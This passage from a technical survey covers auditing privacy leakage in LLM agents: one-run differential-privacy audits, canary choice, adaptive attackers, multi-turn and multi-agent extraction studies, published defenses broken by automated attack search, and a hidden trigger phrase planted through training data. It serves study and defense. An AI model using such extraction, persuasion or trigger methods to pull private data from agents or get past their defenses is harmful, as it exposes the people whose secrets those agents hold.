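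Xia and colleagues also planted a bug of their own, passing the variance of the noise to a function that expects the standard deviation. At a claimed ε of 8, the required standard deviation is 0.85, and squaring it gives 0.72, which is too little noise. The audit reported an ε of 9.6. When ε is small enough that the required standard deviation is above 1, squaring it adds too much noise, so the same bug makes the answers worse but doesn't harm privacy. Programmers who test their code only with small values of ε would miss it.

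### Many canaries in one run

Doing thousands of runs is practical when each one is a short question to a model, but not when each one requires training a model or replaying a year of an assistant's work. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed that one run can be enough if it contains many canaries. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) explains the method and its limits.

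For an assistant's memory, it might work like this. The auditor invents 1,000 facts and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the memory. The assistant does its work once. The attacker then looks at everything it produced and guesses, for as many of the facts as they like, whether each was in the memory. With δ = 0, an attacker who guesses the result of one coin toss can be right with probability at most

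e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is the earlier limit on guessing a secret, for a secret with two values. The guesses are not independent, because they all come from the same run, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor may treat them as if they were. If the attacker makes 100 guesses and 95 are right, ε is at least 2.2 with 95% confidence. If all 100 are right, it is at least 3.5, the same ceiling as for 100 separate runs.

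Xiang, Wang and Wang describe the procedure as sending bits over a noisy channel. Each coin toss is one bit, the system is the channel, and the attacker is the receiver. If the bits arrive with few errors, the channel can't be as noisy as the designer claims. This connects ε with the measures of quantitative information flow. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who already knows all the other tosses can guess the remaining one correctly at most 73% of the time, and the output carries at most 0.16 bits about it.

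However, some systems with no privacy at all pass a one-run audit. Keinan and colleagues give three examples:

- A system picks one record at random and publishes it. The attacker learns about one canary out of 1,000 and has to guess the rest blindly.
- A system publishes all its records with a small probability and otherwise nothing. If that probability is one in eight, seven audits out of eight will find nothing.
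- A system reports only whether the number of planted canaries is odd or even. Someone who knew about all the canaries but one could work out the last with certainty. The auditor's attacker doesn't know about the others, so the report is useless to them.

The last example is the most important in practice, and Keinan and colleagues call the problem interference. Differential privacy protects against someone who knows every record except one, whereas the attacker in a one-run audit may know none of them. An agent that condenses a thousand notes into one summary similarly mixes their effects. An audit with many separate runs avoids this problem because only one canary changes at a time.

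A nonzero δ also weakens the 2023 method, because its error term grows with the number of canaries times δ. In one test with δ = 0.01, it gave no meaningful result with more than 100 canaries. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes this term and accounts for attackers submitting only their most confident guesses. Its bound came close to the true ε in the same test and for Gaussian noise, but in both tests each canary had its own separate noise, so there was no interference. A better formula gives a tighter bound from the same guesses, but no formula will give a high ε if the attacker guesses barely better than chance. The 2025 method also tests for a particular shape of noise, so it depends on the same kind of assumption as the Gaussian method in *SnapAudit*.

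### Choosing the canary

The choice of canary can change an audited ε more than any of these refinements can. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, audited a system that writes artificial texts resembling those on people's devices. A server sends out a list of 8,192 candidate texts, each device votes for the ones closest to its owner's writing, and the server sees the vote totals with noise added. The auditors replaced 64 candidates with texts that would attract the votes of one canary user.

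The system's ε was 1.695. The best attack gave a lower bound of 0.68 when the canary user was a real person with ordinary reviews or tweets, and about 1.1 when the canary user's texts were random strings. Each test had a million trials with the canary and a million without, so the number of trials didn't limit the results. The bound was higher for random strings because they resemble nobody else's writing, so the votes for them stand out.

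An audit with realistic canaries estimates the risk to people whose writing is typical. Auditors use strange canaries to look for the worst case, which ε is meant to cover. Text from a user with an unusual illness or a rare native language may resemble a strange canary more than it resembles the average user's text.

Moderately strange canaries can work better than the strangest ones, though. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) audited models trained on company emails, planting 3,000 canaries in the training data and holding out 3,000 similar ones for comparison. Strings of random tokens often worked poorly because the training method changed only a small part of the model, and that part couldn't memorize them. The best canaries were emails a language model wrote at a high temperature, which makes the wording odd but leaves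 some structure.

This mattered most in a test with very little noise, where the formal guarantee was so weak as to be practically meaningless. With emails of this kind as canaries, the audit detected leakage above the level that Mitchell and colleagues consider worrying, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. None of the five older kinds of canary revealed leakage above that level, so an auditor who used only those would have found no reason to reject the model.

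Auditing an agent also requires a model that can act on the attacker's question. With large models, Choi and colleagues got good results from random hexadecimal strings and a question that quoted the string. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker was right only 50.2% of the time even when the system added no noise. They suggest that small models don't follow the instructions in the question well enough. But Xia and colleagues audited a vote with the same model and came within 0.2 of every claimed ε, as the table above shows, so the model was leaking, or at least could be made to leak.

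### What an audit adds to a proof

A low audited ε therefore does not prove that the system is private. The attacker may have chosen the wrong canary, asked the wrong question, set a poor threshold or stopped too soon, and any of these mistakes can also produce a low ε. Mitchell and colleagues call a low result a necessary but often insufficient condition for considering a model private. Without a proof, the true ε can be anything above the audited value.

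A proof gives an upper limit on ε and an audit gives a lower limit, so the true value lies between them. For the corrected vote with a claimed ε of 8, the range is 7.92 to 8, so a better proof could hardly lower the claim. For the average of answers, the range is 5.65 to 8. Xia and colleagues attribute this wider gap to the canary. The noise is meant to hide answers whose embeddings are 2 apart, but the most distant pair of sentences they could find was about 1.5 apart. A more distant pair might exist, so the designer can't safely reduce the noise.

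An audit can also show that a proof is wrong or that it doesn't describe the software. Both papers by Xiang and colleagues list examples that don't involve agents. Several published versions of a standard method called the sparse vector technique were less private than claimed. Other systems had sound proofs, but their software reused random seeds or rounded numbers in a way that revealed what the noise was hiding, and rereading the proofs would not have uncovered these errors.

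An audit finds such faults only in the parts of the system it runs. *SnapAudit* simulates the noise separately from the live system, so it would miss a random seed that only the live system reuses. Choi and colleagues audit one question per run because the guarantees they test cover a single answer. They leave open what an attacker could learn over a longer conversation by using each reply to refine the next question.

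## How adaptive attackers change the numbers

An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the agent. An adaptive attacker uses what the agent reveals, or knowledge of the agent's defenses, to find a better attack. Such an attacker can often succeed against an agent that withstood every attack on a fixed list.

### Three ways to adapt

An attacker can adapt by choosing each question based on earlier answers, as people do in conversation. An attacker who knows how a defense works can also search for an attack that gets past it, perhaps by trying thousands of versions on a copy of the system. A third method is to train a decoder on the model that the agent uses, so that it can extract the secret from harmless-looking replies. Fairoze and colleagues combined a decoder with questions based on earlier answers in the adaptive requests that recovered most of Opus's four-digit numbers.

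A success rate therefore needs two labels, the class of attacks and the attack budget, which is the number of queries, tokens or training examples the attacker may use. What a tester would like to know is

S(A, b) = the highest success rate of any attack in class A that costs at most b.

S never falls when the budget grows or the class of attacks widens. Testing a few attacks gives only a lower bound on S, because an untested attack might do better.

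*Spore* (2026) shows how much the class matters. The paper proposes a new attack on personal data in an agent's memory and compares it with two older ones, ICA and MEXTRA. The table shows the share of secrets that each attack recovered at least once, in one try and in five:

| Model | ICA, 1 try / 5 tries | MEXTRA, 1 try / 5 tries | Spore, 1 try / 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 70% / 80% |
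| GPT-5.4 | 10% / 28% | 20% / 54% | 69% / 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63% / 89% | 1% / 5% | 61% / 90% |

Someone who tested Opus with only the older attacks would have found no leaks, even with more tries. The ranking of the other two models depends on which older attack the tester picks. Spore used about as many tokens as MEXTRA and far fewer than ICA, so higher token use doesn't explain its success.

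### The code in one of two folders

A hypothetical agent keeps an 8-bit code in folder A or folder B, with equal probability. An adversary can ask which folder is right, or ask for the contents of either one. The right folder returns the code, and the wrong one returns a decoy, which is a new random 8-bit number each time. The adversary has two questions:

| Questions | Code appears in a reply | Adversary names the code | Bits learned about code and folder |
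|---|---|---|---|
| Folder A, then folder B | 100% | 50.2% | 8 |
| Which folder is right, then folder A | 50.2% | 50.2% | 5 |
| Which folder is right, then that folder | 100% | 100% | 9 |

Only the last row shows an adaptive attack, in which the second question depends on the first answer. No fixed pair of questions does better than 50.2%. In the first row, a text search would find the code in every run, but the adversary has two numbers and can't tell which one is the code.

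The code and the folder together hold 9 bits. Asking for folder A first reveals 4 of them. The reply is equally likely to be any of 256 numbers, so it has 8 bits of entropy, but half the time it is a random decoy, and decoys account for 4 of those bits on average. Asking which folder is right reveals just 1 bit, but it is the better first question because the next answer then reveals 8 bits. An adversary who always picks the question that immediately reveals the most would start with folder A and end up guessing.

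*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* has a more extreme example. One of N envelopes contains a secret, and each of the others contains the number of that envelope. An adversary who reads each envelope's contents before choosing the next needs to open at most two, while one who chooses them all in advance needs to open N − 1.

The same paper proves that a long enough fixed list of questions reveals at least as much as an adaptive attack, provided the system doesn't remember earlier questions. If the attack asks at most l questions, chosen from d different ones, a list that repeats each of the d questions l times is long enough. If the system always gives the same answer to the same question, asking each one once is enough. In the folder example, a fixed list of all three questions always recovers the code. A tester could use this result for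 a database with 20 searchable fields, but an agent accepts any message, so the list would be too long to use.

Success rates and first answers don't determine how quickly an adaptive search will work, either. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) built two families of 48 image classifiers to study the search for a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a classifier give a chosen label. Every candidate pattern has the same success rate in both families, and every first query yields the same number of bits about which classifier is in use. Still, the best adaptive search needs at most 5 queries in one family and 15 in the other. In the faster family, each answer can rule out half of the main group of candidates, while in the slower one it may rule out only one. The gap grows without limit as the families get larger.

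### A formula for the number of queries

If a developer knew how many bits each query leaks, it would be useful to calculate how many queries an attacker needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, offer a theorem for this. Let η be the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. (The paper calls it ε, but it is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.) Let I_max be the most information that any single query reveals about the secret under the prior. The theorem states that every attacker, adaptive or not, needs at least

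log₂(1/η) / I_max

queries. Two small examples show that this is wrong.

If the secret is the result of a fair coin toss and the agent reveals it when asked, a single query leaks 1 bit and the attacker never fails. The theorem nevertheless requires ten queries for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Its proof relies on Fano's inequality, which limits how much of the secret an attacker can leave unlearned. An attacker never needs to learn more than the secret's entropy, which is 1 bit here, but log₂(1/η) grows without limit as the failure rate η gets smaller.

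The folder example shows a second error in the proof. Two adaptive queries leak all 9 bits, but the proof's reasoning would limit them to 8, since no first query leaks more than 4. The proof counts I_max once for each query, even though I_max applies only to an attacker who has not learned anything yet. Once the attacker knows the right folder, the next query leaks 8 bits.

A correct bound for K equally likely secrets is

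number of queries ≥ ((1 − η) log₂ K − 1) / C,

where C is the Shannon capacity of the leakiest query, which is the right kind of capacity for Fano's inequality. The proof has two steps:

1. Whatever the attacker has learned so far amounts to a new prior, so the next query reveals at most C bits on average. By the chain rule, N queries reveal at most N × C bits.
2. By Fano's inequality, an attacker who fails with probability at most η must have learned at least (1 − η) log₂ K − 1 bits.

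The first step requires new randomness in every reply, so anything hidden that stays the same between queries, such as the right folder, has to count as part of the secret.

Kaneko and Baldwin use the same numerator for longer secrets but divide by the information under the original prior. The result holds for attackers who don't adapt, but it can fail for those who do. Suppose there are four folders instead of two. The code and folder together now hold 10 bits, and no first query reveals more than 2, so the formula gives a minimum of five queries. An adaptive attacker still needs only two, which matches the corrected bound with C = 8.

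The corrected bound is safe, but it can be far too low. Each attempt at a keypad can reveal at most 1 bit, so the bound for learning a four-digit PIN with certainty is only 13 attempts, although an attacker may need 9,999. The bound is also useless for free text, because one long reply could in principle contain the whole secret. It works best for agents with few possible outputs. If an agent can give only four fixed replies and leaks nothing through timing, an attacker needs at least seven queries for an even chance of learning a random nine-digit number.

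The original formula is roughly right for weak, noisy leaks. The agent whose sign-off correctly indicates a diagnosis two times out of three leaks 0.082 bits per email. The formula gives 143 as the number of emails an attacker needs to reduce the chance of a wrong guess to 0.03%, and the true number is about 100.

### What the seven models showed

Kaneko and Baldwin also ran experiments on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The attackers tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions, get harmful answers, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. They saw the model's answers and, in some settings, its written reasoning, the probabilities it gave to its words, or both. The adaptive attackers used this information to improve their next attempt, while the non-adaptive ones kept rewording the request, up to 2,000 queries.

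For each setting, the paper plots the number of queries needed against the estimated bits per query, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means doubling the bits per query halves the number of queries needed. The average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97 for adaptive attackers and between −0.32 and 0.26 for non-adaptive attackers. One adaptive result for DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from −1 at the 5% level, although the paper's text reports no such differences. About one false positive is expected by chance in 21 such tests.

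The slopes do not support the theorem over the corrected version. Neither numerator depends on the bits per query, so a slope of −1 fits both. The flat slopes for non-adaptive attackers also partly follow from how those attackers work, since an attacker who only rewords a request does not use the extra information.

The estimates of bits per query also measure information about whether an attack succeeded, which is at most 1 bit, rather than information about the hidden text. Kaneko and Baldwin take the highest of three estimates designed as lower bounds, one of them from MINE, but guaranteeing a minimum number of queries requires an upper bound on the leak. Politis and Pappas give an example in which an estimate of this type is zero although the output carries 8 bits, so dividing by it would make the agent look perfectly safe.

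The query counts don't depend on any of this. Adaptive attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the model's answers, about 100 when they also saw word probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw its reasoning. Developers therefore have good reason to hide word probabilities and reasoning from strangers, even though they can't use the theorem to decide how many queries to allow.

*Spore* repeats the uncorrected formula and calculates the bits per query from how fast the attacker's failure rate falls. This doesn't measure information about the secret. If each try independently has a 50% chance of recovering the whole secret, each new try halves the failure rate, so the calculation would give 1 bit per query whether the secret is a four-digit PIN or a nine-digit number.

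### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

Once a set of attacks is public, developers can train on it or write instructions that block it. The measured attack success rate then falls, even if the agent is no better at resisting new attacks.

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, simulated this process. One agent holds private information about a person, and another tries to get it over several rounds of messages. A language model studies the transcripts and rewrites the attacker's instructions, then does the same for the defender. The score, called leak velocity, is 100% if every private item leaks in the defender's first action. It is lower if items leak later, and zero if nothing leaks. With GPT-4.1 mini on both sides, it changed as follows:

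| Attack | Defense | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 3.4% |
| Rewritten | Initial | 76.0% |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 2.5% |
| Rewritten twice | Rewritten | 42.2% |
| Rewritten twice | Rewritten twice | 7.1% |

With the first rewritten attacks, the score fell from 76.0% to 2.5%, but the next round of attacks raised it to 42.2%. A tester who kept using the first set might have wrongly considered the problem solved. Attacks are also less effective on a different model. The attacks that scored 42.2% scored only 6.8% against the larger GPT-4.1 with the same defensive instructions. A model can therefore do well in a test only because nobody has tuned the attacks to it.

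*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tested new attacks on three defenses that appear to come from Zhang and Yang's search. The strongest attack caused leaks in 55% of runs against the first defense, 76% against the second and 70% against the third. The later defenses therefore did worse than the first against an attack they had not been built to stop.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this effect, and it covers jailbreaks and prompt injections in general. It tested 12 published defenses, which variously add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter suspicious text, or run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. Nasr and colleagues chose an automated search method for each defense and raised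 the rate above 90% for most of them. For two defenses that rely on instructions, the rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95%, and for one that relies on training, it rose from 2% to 96%. A filter called PIGuard was somewhat more resistant, with an attack success rate of 71%.

Tests of MELON separate the effect of knowing the defense from the effect of searching harder. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Searches for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of its design, so keeping the design secret would have stopped few attacks.

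Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who between them beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of these, the participants succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favors the participants, because only one of them had to beat each challenge, but it still shows that an automated search can miss attacks that people find.

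A judge's false positives matter more when an attacker searches for attacks. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a search through 1,000 failed attempts will produce about ten apparent successes, and a search guided by the judge's verdicts will steer toward more of them. Nasr and colleagues saw automated attackers raise their scores without achieving the goal, so they checked the apparent successes by hand.

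Some defenses do survive adaptive tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) presents AREA, a defense for an application's hidden instructions. Leakage stayed low even when the attackers knew how AREA worked. According to the paper, these attackers cannot directly see whether they have succeeded. The adversary in the folder example who holds two numbers is in the same position. A filter is easier to attack when the attacker can see its verdicts, as the search by Nasr and colleagues could. A report should therefore state what feedback the attacker received.

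### Privacy attacks in longer conversations

Privacy attacks often need several steps, because an attacker can start with ordinary questions and follow up on whatever the agent reveals. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tests for such attacks with an audit called CMPL. An agent handles an insurance claim or schedules a job interview, with a record that labels each fact as appropriate or inappropriate to share. The attacker poses as the other party and revises its plan after each reply, for up to 100 turns. A judge that knows the private information checks for a leak after every turn.

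In the insurance task, two versions of the new attacker obtained the patient's family medical history in 65% and 75% of cases. An older multi-turn attack succeeded in 55% of cases, and an older attack that sends single, unrelated messages succeeded in 15%, even with 100 tries per patient. In the scheduling task, the new attacks succeeded in 35% to 55% of cases, while both older ones failed every time.

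Each of these figures comes from only 20 people. When an attack causes no leaks in 20 cases, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is 13.9%. That limit applies only to the attack tested, so it is consistent with CMPL's rates of at least 35%. More runs of the older attacks would have lowered the limit and made it even more misleading about a stronger attacker.

The attacker's model also mattered. The attack succeeded against 11 of 20 patients when the attacker used a model with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 32 billion, and 18 with 70 billion. Only the difference between the results for the smallest and largest models is clearly more than chance. The defending agent was the same each time, so its leak rate could rise just because attackers get better models.

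Das and colleagues estimate that the chance of a leak per turn in the scheduling task was highest after 10 to 20 turns for one attacker and fell from the start for the other. They suggest the chance falls because the attacker becomes less inventive. Another likely reason is that the most easily persuaded agents have already leaked by then. Without an attacker, the agents usually finished their tasks in two to five turns. A service could therefore end unusually long conversations with little effect on honest users, although an attacker could start again.

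CMPL also counts secrets that the attacker infers. In one case, the agent mentioned an antidepressant and the attacker correctly concluded that the patient had depression. One attacker worked out the mental health condition of 70% of patients by inference. But it also guessed a condition for every patient who had none, so acting on its guesses would harm people about whom the agent had leaked nothing.

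### One attacker or four

*SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of attackers, who can back up one another's requests, is more dangerous than a single attacker. In its simulated group chats at hospitals, law firms, banks and software companies, the target agent can look up a confidential record, but its instructions forbid it to post any of five protected fields. The agent faces either one attacker or four who can also plan in a private channel. Both sides have 200,000 tokens, and the group's planning counts toward its total.

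All the attackers used the model GLM 5.2. Each target went through 24 scenarios with each of seven styles of persuasion, which makes 168 runs against one attacker and 168 against four. A run ended at the first leak.

| Target model | Runs with a leak, one attacker | Runs with a leak, four attackers | Fields leaked on average, one / four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85% / 68% |
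| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 92% / 74% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 38% / 25% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |

Four attackers never did better overall than one. The leak rate ranged from 0% to 99.4% depending on the target model, while the number of attackers changed it by at most 14.3 percentage points.

This result depends partly on how Farajidizaji and colleagues count the token budget. They count the conversation so far again each time an attacker reads it, so four attackers and the program that schedules them use up tokens quickly. A group might do better if the comparison allowed equal numbers of messages to the target. The attackers also shared one style of persuasion per run and were not allowed to invent emergencies or claim false authority. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of group was a poor use of a fixed budget,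 but not whether a better-organized group would be too.

A low leak rate may be less reassuring against an attacker who can try again. GLM 5.2 leaked in one of 168 runs with a single attacker. If every conversation had the same independent chance of a leak, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one leak after about 116 conversations. An attacker who finds a scenario that works can also reuse it. GLM's only leak happened under one of the seven attack styles, in one of the 24 runs that used that style.

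### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers know the defense and have plenty of computing power. Almost any defense fails against such attackers, and developers can't tell an attack that takes little computing power from one that nobody would carry out. A developer might object that few criminals would run a cluster of processors for days to learn about someone's dentist appointment.

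Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how expensive it is to break. Security researchers have long taken the same approach, because a test with a weak attacker measures the attacker's limits. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with good encryption. But breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone can carry out, whereas many attackers can afford 24 hours on rented processors.

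The objection is still reasonable, and the best answer is to report the attacker's success rate at each level of spending, so that a developer can decide which levels are relevant. Suppose that each conversation with an agent like GLM 5.2 costs the attacker $1 and has an independent 1 in 168 chance of producing a leak. A leak then costs $168 on average, which is a low price for a bank login but far more than a seat preference is worth.

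Estimates of an attacker's effort should include preparation. Training a decoder may take tens of thousands of examples, but the attacker can use it on every agent that runs the same model, so the effort per victim may be small. A way past a popular filter can likewise be reused on other agents that have the filter. An attack that takes too much effort to use on one person may therefore be worthwhile when there are many targets.

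Fixed budgets also make comparisons fairer, but they can favor the wrong defense. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defense the same tasks and the same planted attacks, and it excludes adaptive attackers that work over several turns. It argues that a comparison means little if one defense faces a stronger attack than another. Nasr and colleagues instead pick the attack most likely to defeat each defense, so they warn against using their results to rank defenses. A fair test of adaptive attackers would keep the budget equal and let the attack vary, as *SwarmLeak* does with tokens.

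Even a full curve covers only the attacks that someone tried. In the CMPL scheduling task, both older attacks stayed at zero for all 100 turns, but a different attacker succeeded up to 55% of the time. Privacy filters and RootGuard avoid this particular problem because their limits hold whatever the attacker asks next.

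## Which guarantees an evaluation can support

An evaluation needs different evidence to support each of these claims about an agent: "we got the PIN out of it", "fewer than 1% of our test tasks leak" and "nobody can get the PIN out".

One successful attack proves that the agent leaks, once the tester has ruled out a lucky guess and a mistaken judge. It also gives a lower bound on the leakage, however strange the scenario, because a better attacker would get at least as much. To support a claim about test tasks, the tester must draw scenarios and attacks at random from a fixed set, and the resulting confidence limit on the leak rate holds only for that set. The claim that nobody can get the PIN out covers attacks that no one has thought of yet. To support it, the tester must know how the system is built, unless the system accepts so few inputs that the tester can try them all.

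Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and ran each model on all 4,096 prompts of a small, fixed grammar. In 30 cases, at least one prompt drew out the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would have missed, on average, 41% of these leaks.

If only one prompt in a set of 4,096 leaks, a sample of 256 misses it 94% of the time. Even after 256 clean results, up to 46 of the 4,096 prompts (1.1%) could still leak at 95% confidence, and an attacker needs only one of them. This bound is about what the 3/n rule gives for zero observed leaks.

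Trying every prompt removes this uncertainty, but the result holds only for the exact set-up tested. When Feng and Stiller fed prompts to the models in batches instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for one of 48 pairs of secret and model. Batching can slightly change a model's arithmetic, which sometimes changes a word in its output.

### A leak behind one phrase in a trillion

Suppose an agent protects its PIN in every conversation except those that contain one particular phrase, which makes it write out the PIN. There are 2⁴⁰ possible phrases, or about 1.1 trillion. A tester who tries a million of them at random finds the right one with probability

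10⁶ / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000009,

or about one in a million. For a 95% chance of finding it, the tester would need about a trillion queries, which would take 33 years at 1,000 queries a second.

The million clean queries support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 in a million random phrases cause a leak. But someone who knows the phrase, perhaps because they planted it in the model's training data, will get the PIN every time. An adaptive search won't help the tester find the phrase if the agent answers all wrong phrases in the same way, because the tester can't tell from the answers which guesses are closer.

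Nobody has shown that ordinary agents contain such a trigger. But Feng and Stiller cite cryptographic results from 2022 and 2024 showing that, under certain assumptions, someone can hide a trigger in a model so well that no practical search will find it. The defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke are a milder case, since few attacks on a fixed list caused leaks but an attacker who searched could easily find ones that did.

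Access to the model's weights does not solve the problem in general. Feng and Stiller prove that a given leak is easy to check by running the prompt, but that certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete. Every known method therefore takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the prompt in the worst case. Most computer scientists also believe that there is no short proof that would let someone else confirm the result quickly.

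These are worst-case results, so a particular model could still be easy to certify. Feng and Stiller describe a simplified kind of model that can be certified efficiently. Its early layers process only short stretches of text, and a single component at the end combines the whole prompt. Certification can be as hard as in the general case once a model has two layers that each process the whole prompt, and the models behind today's agents have dozens of layers.

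### No free lunch for leakage estimates

Even a very good decoder can't replace knowledge of the system. Cherubin and colleagues explain why, using the "no free lunch" theorem from machine learning. Suppose two methods learn to guess secrets from outputs and are tested only on outputs that were not in their training data. Averaged over all possible systems, with every system counted equally, they make the same number of errors, even if one of them guesses at random. No method can therefore guarantee an accurate estimate on every system from a limited number of runs.

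Cherubin and colleagues built a system with two secrets and 10,000 numbered outputs to show how a sensible decoder can fail. Neighboring numbers always belong to different secrets, as with odd and even, so anyone who knows the pattern can read the secret from every output. A decoder that assumes similar outputs come from the same secret tends to pick the wrong one, and for a range of sample sizes it does worse than guessing. A tester who relied on that score would wrongly report no leakage. The decoder needed 62,325 examples to get close to the correct result, while simple counting needed 22,908.

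Cherubin and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Boreale and Paolini about programs that always give the same output for the same input. Without substantial prior knowledge of the output distribution, no estimator does better than trying every input.

The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds because it averages over systems that mostly have no pattern. Language models do have patterns, which is why the decoders of Fairoze and colleagues worked on unseen numbers. The theorem also doesn't invalidate lower bounds. It does mean that a tester whose decoder finds nothing can't conclude that there is nothing to find, unless the tester can explain why the decoder suits the system.

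### Limits that come from the design

Training and instructions can make leaks rarer, but *TRAP* (2026), a test of whether agents can use private data without revealing it, includes a proof that they cannot reduce the probability of a leak to zero. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some chance of coming next, so any text, including the secret, has some chance of appearing.

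The proof shows less than it seems to, because even a model that has never seen the PIN has some chance of writing it, and that isn't a leak. Software that discards very unlikely tokens before choosing the next one can also make the probability exactly zero. But the recommendation in *TRAP* doesn't depend on the proof. A developer who wants a firm limit should keep the secret from reaching the output, however unlikely the model is to write it.

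The simplest way to guarantee that a model won't leak a secret is not to give it the secret. If the model has to use the secret, the developer can restrict what it may send. A choice among m fixed replies, like the support agent's four, leaks at most log₂ m bits, because each of the m terms in the formula for maximal leakage is at most 1. According to *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026), this holds for any secret and any computation with a finite number of outputs, even one that uses no randomness. The limit holds whether the model is honest, confused or under an attacker's control.

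If each reply has m possible values, n replies can form mⁿ sequences, so they can leak at most n × log₂ m bits. This limit holds even if an attacker chooses each question after reading the last answer.

The difficulty is in counting m, because it has to include everything the observer can tell apart. Take an agent with four replies and a limit of 2 bits:

- If the agent can also stay silent, there are five options and the limit is 2.3 bits.
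- If it can answer in any second of the following minute, and the observer has a clock, there are 240 options and the limit is 7.9 bits.
- If it offers four free hours out of a 40-hour week instead of choosing a fixed reply, it can send 91,390 different messages, and the limit is 16.5 bits.

The developer can remove the first two problems by having ordinary software send exactly one reply at a fixed time. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for running many agents together and proposes counting the information each agent sends against a budget, but the system doesn't enforce such a budget yet.

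A limit on how many bits an agent can leak also protects only secrets that are larger than the limit. An agent that can choose among only four replies leaks at most two bits, which raises the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN from 1 in 10,000 to at most 4 in 10,000. But the same four replies can completely reveal whether someone has a diagnosis, because that is only one bit.

### Typed outputs

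Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies a size limit to tool calls. A "skill" here is a package of instructions and scripts for an agent. It comes with a list D of declared permissions, such as reading a folder or fetching pages from one website. The software between the model and the outside world rejects any tool call that needs a permission outside the list. Each call therefore names one of |D| permissions or ends in a refusal, and Metere concludes that even a fully manipulated model can leak at most

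log₂(|D| + 1)

bits per call. For the example skill in the paper, which ends up with three permissions, this is 2 bits.

The formula counts only the name of the permission. The skill is allowed to fetch any page under a certain web address, and the rest of the address is free text. A manipulated model could put a whole access code there, and whoever runs the website would receive it in a single permitted call. The bound would cover this only if the model also had to choose the arguments from a fixed list.

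Metere's method is still useful for its main purpose, showing that a skill uses no permission it didn't declare. In the example, an automatic check of the skill's script found that the script also wrote files, which nobody had declared. The guarantee assumes that the surrounding software is correct. It doesn't cover timing or the agent's ordinary messages to the user, which need no permission.

### Labels on private data

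A scheduling assistant limited to four possible replies is of little use. Information flow control allows free text but restricts where it can go. *SPA* (2026) gives the confidentiality rule that sensitive data should not flow to a destination that isn't authorized to receive it. The rule dates from work on military computers in the 1970s.

To enforce the rule, software labels each piece of data and passes the label on to everything derived from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that list who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before every tool call that sends data out, the software checks the recipients against the data's label and blocks the call if any recipient is missing from it.

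The problem is that once the model has read a private email, everything it writes carries the email's label, because nobody can tell which words depend on the email. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, can keep restricted text out of the model's input. The model receives only a name for the text, such as "email 1", and can call a tool to send "email 1" to someone without reading it. If the task depends on the contents, a second model without tools can answer a yes-or-no question about them. That answer carries at most one bit, so a policy can restrict it less than free text.

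*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) does something similar in a programming language. Confidential text is stored in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that would show the contents to an untrusted model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with prompt injections. The injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against one that enforced the labels. The protection made the agent less useful, as these completion rates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, show:

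| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Chat | 93% | 20% | 48% |

A stronger model did better with FIDES, completing 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

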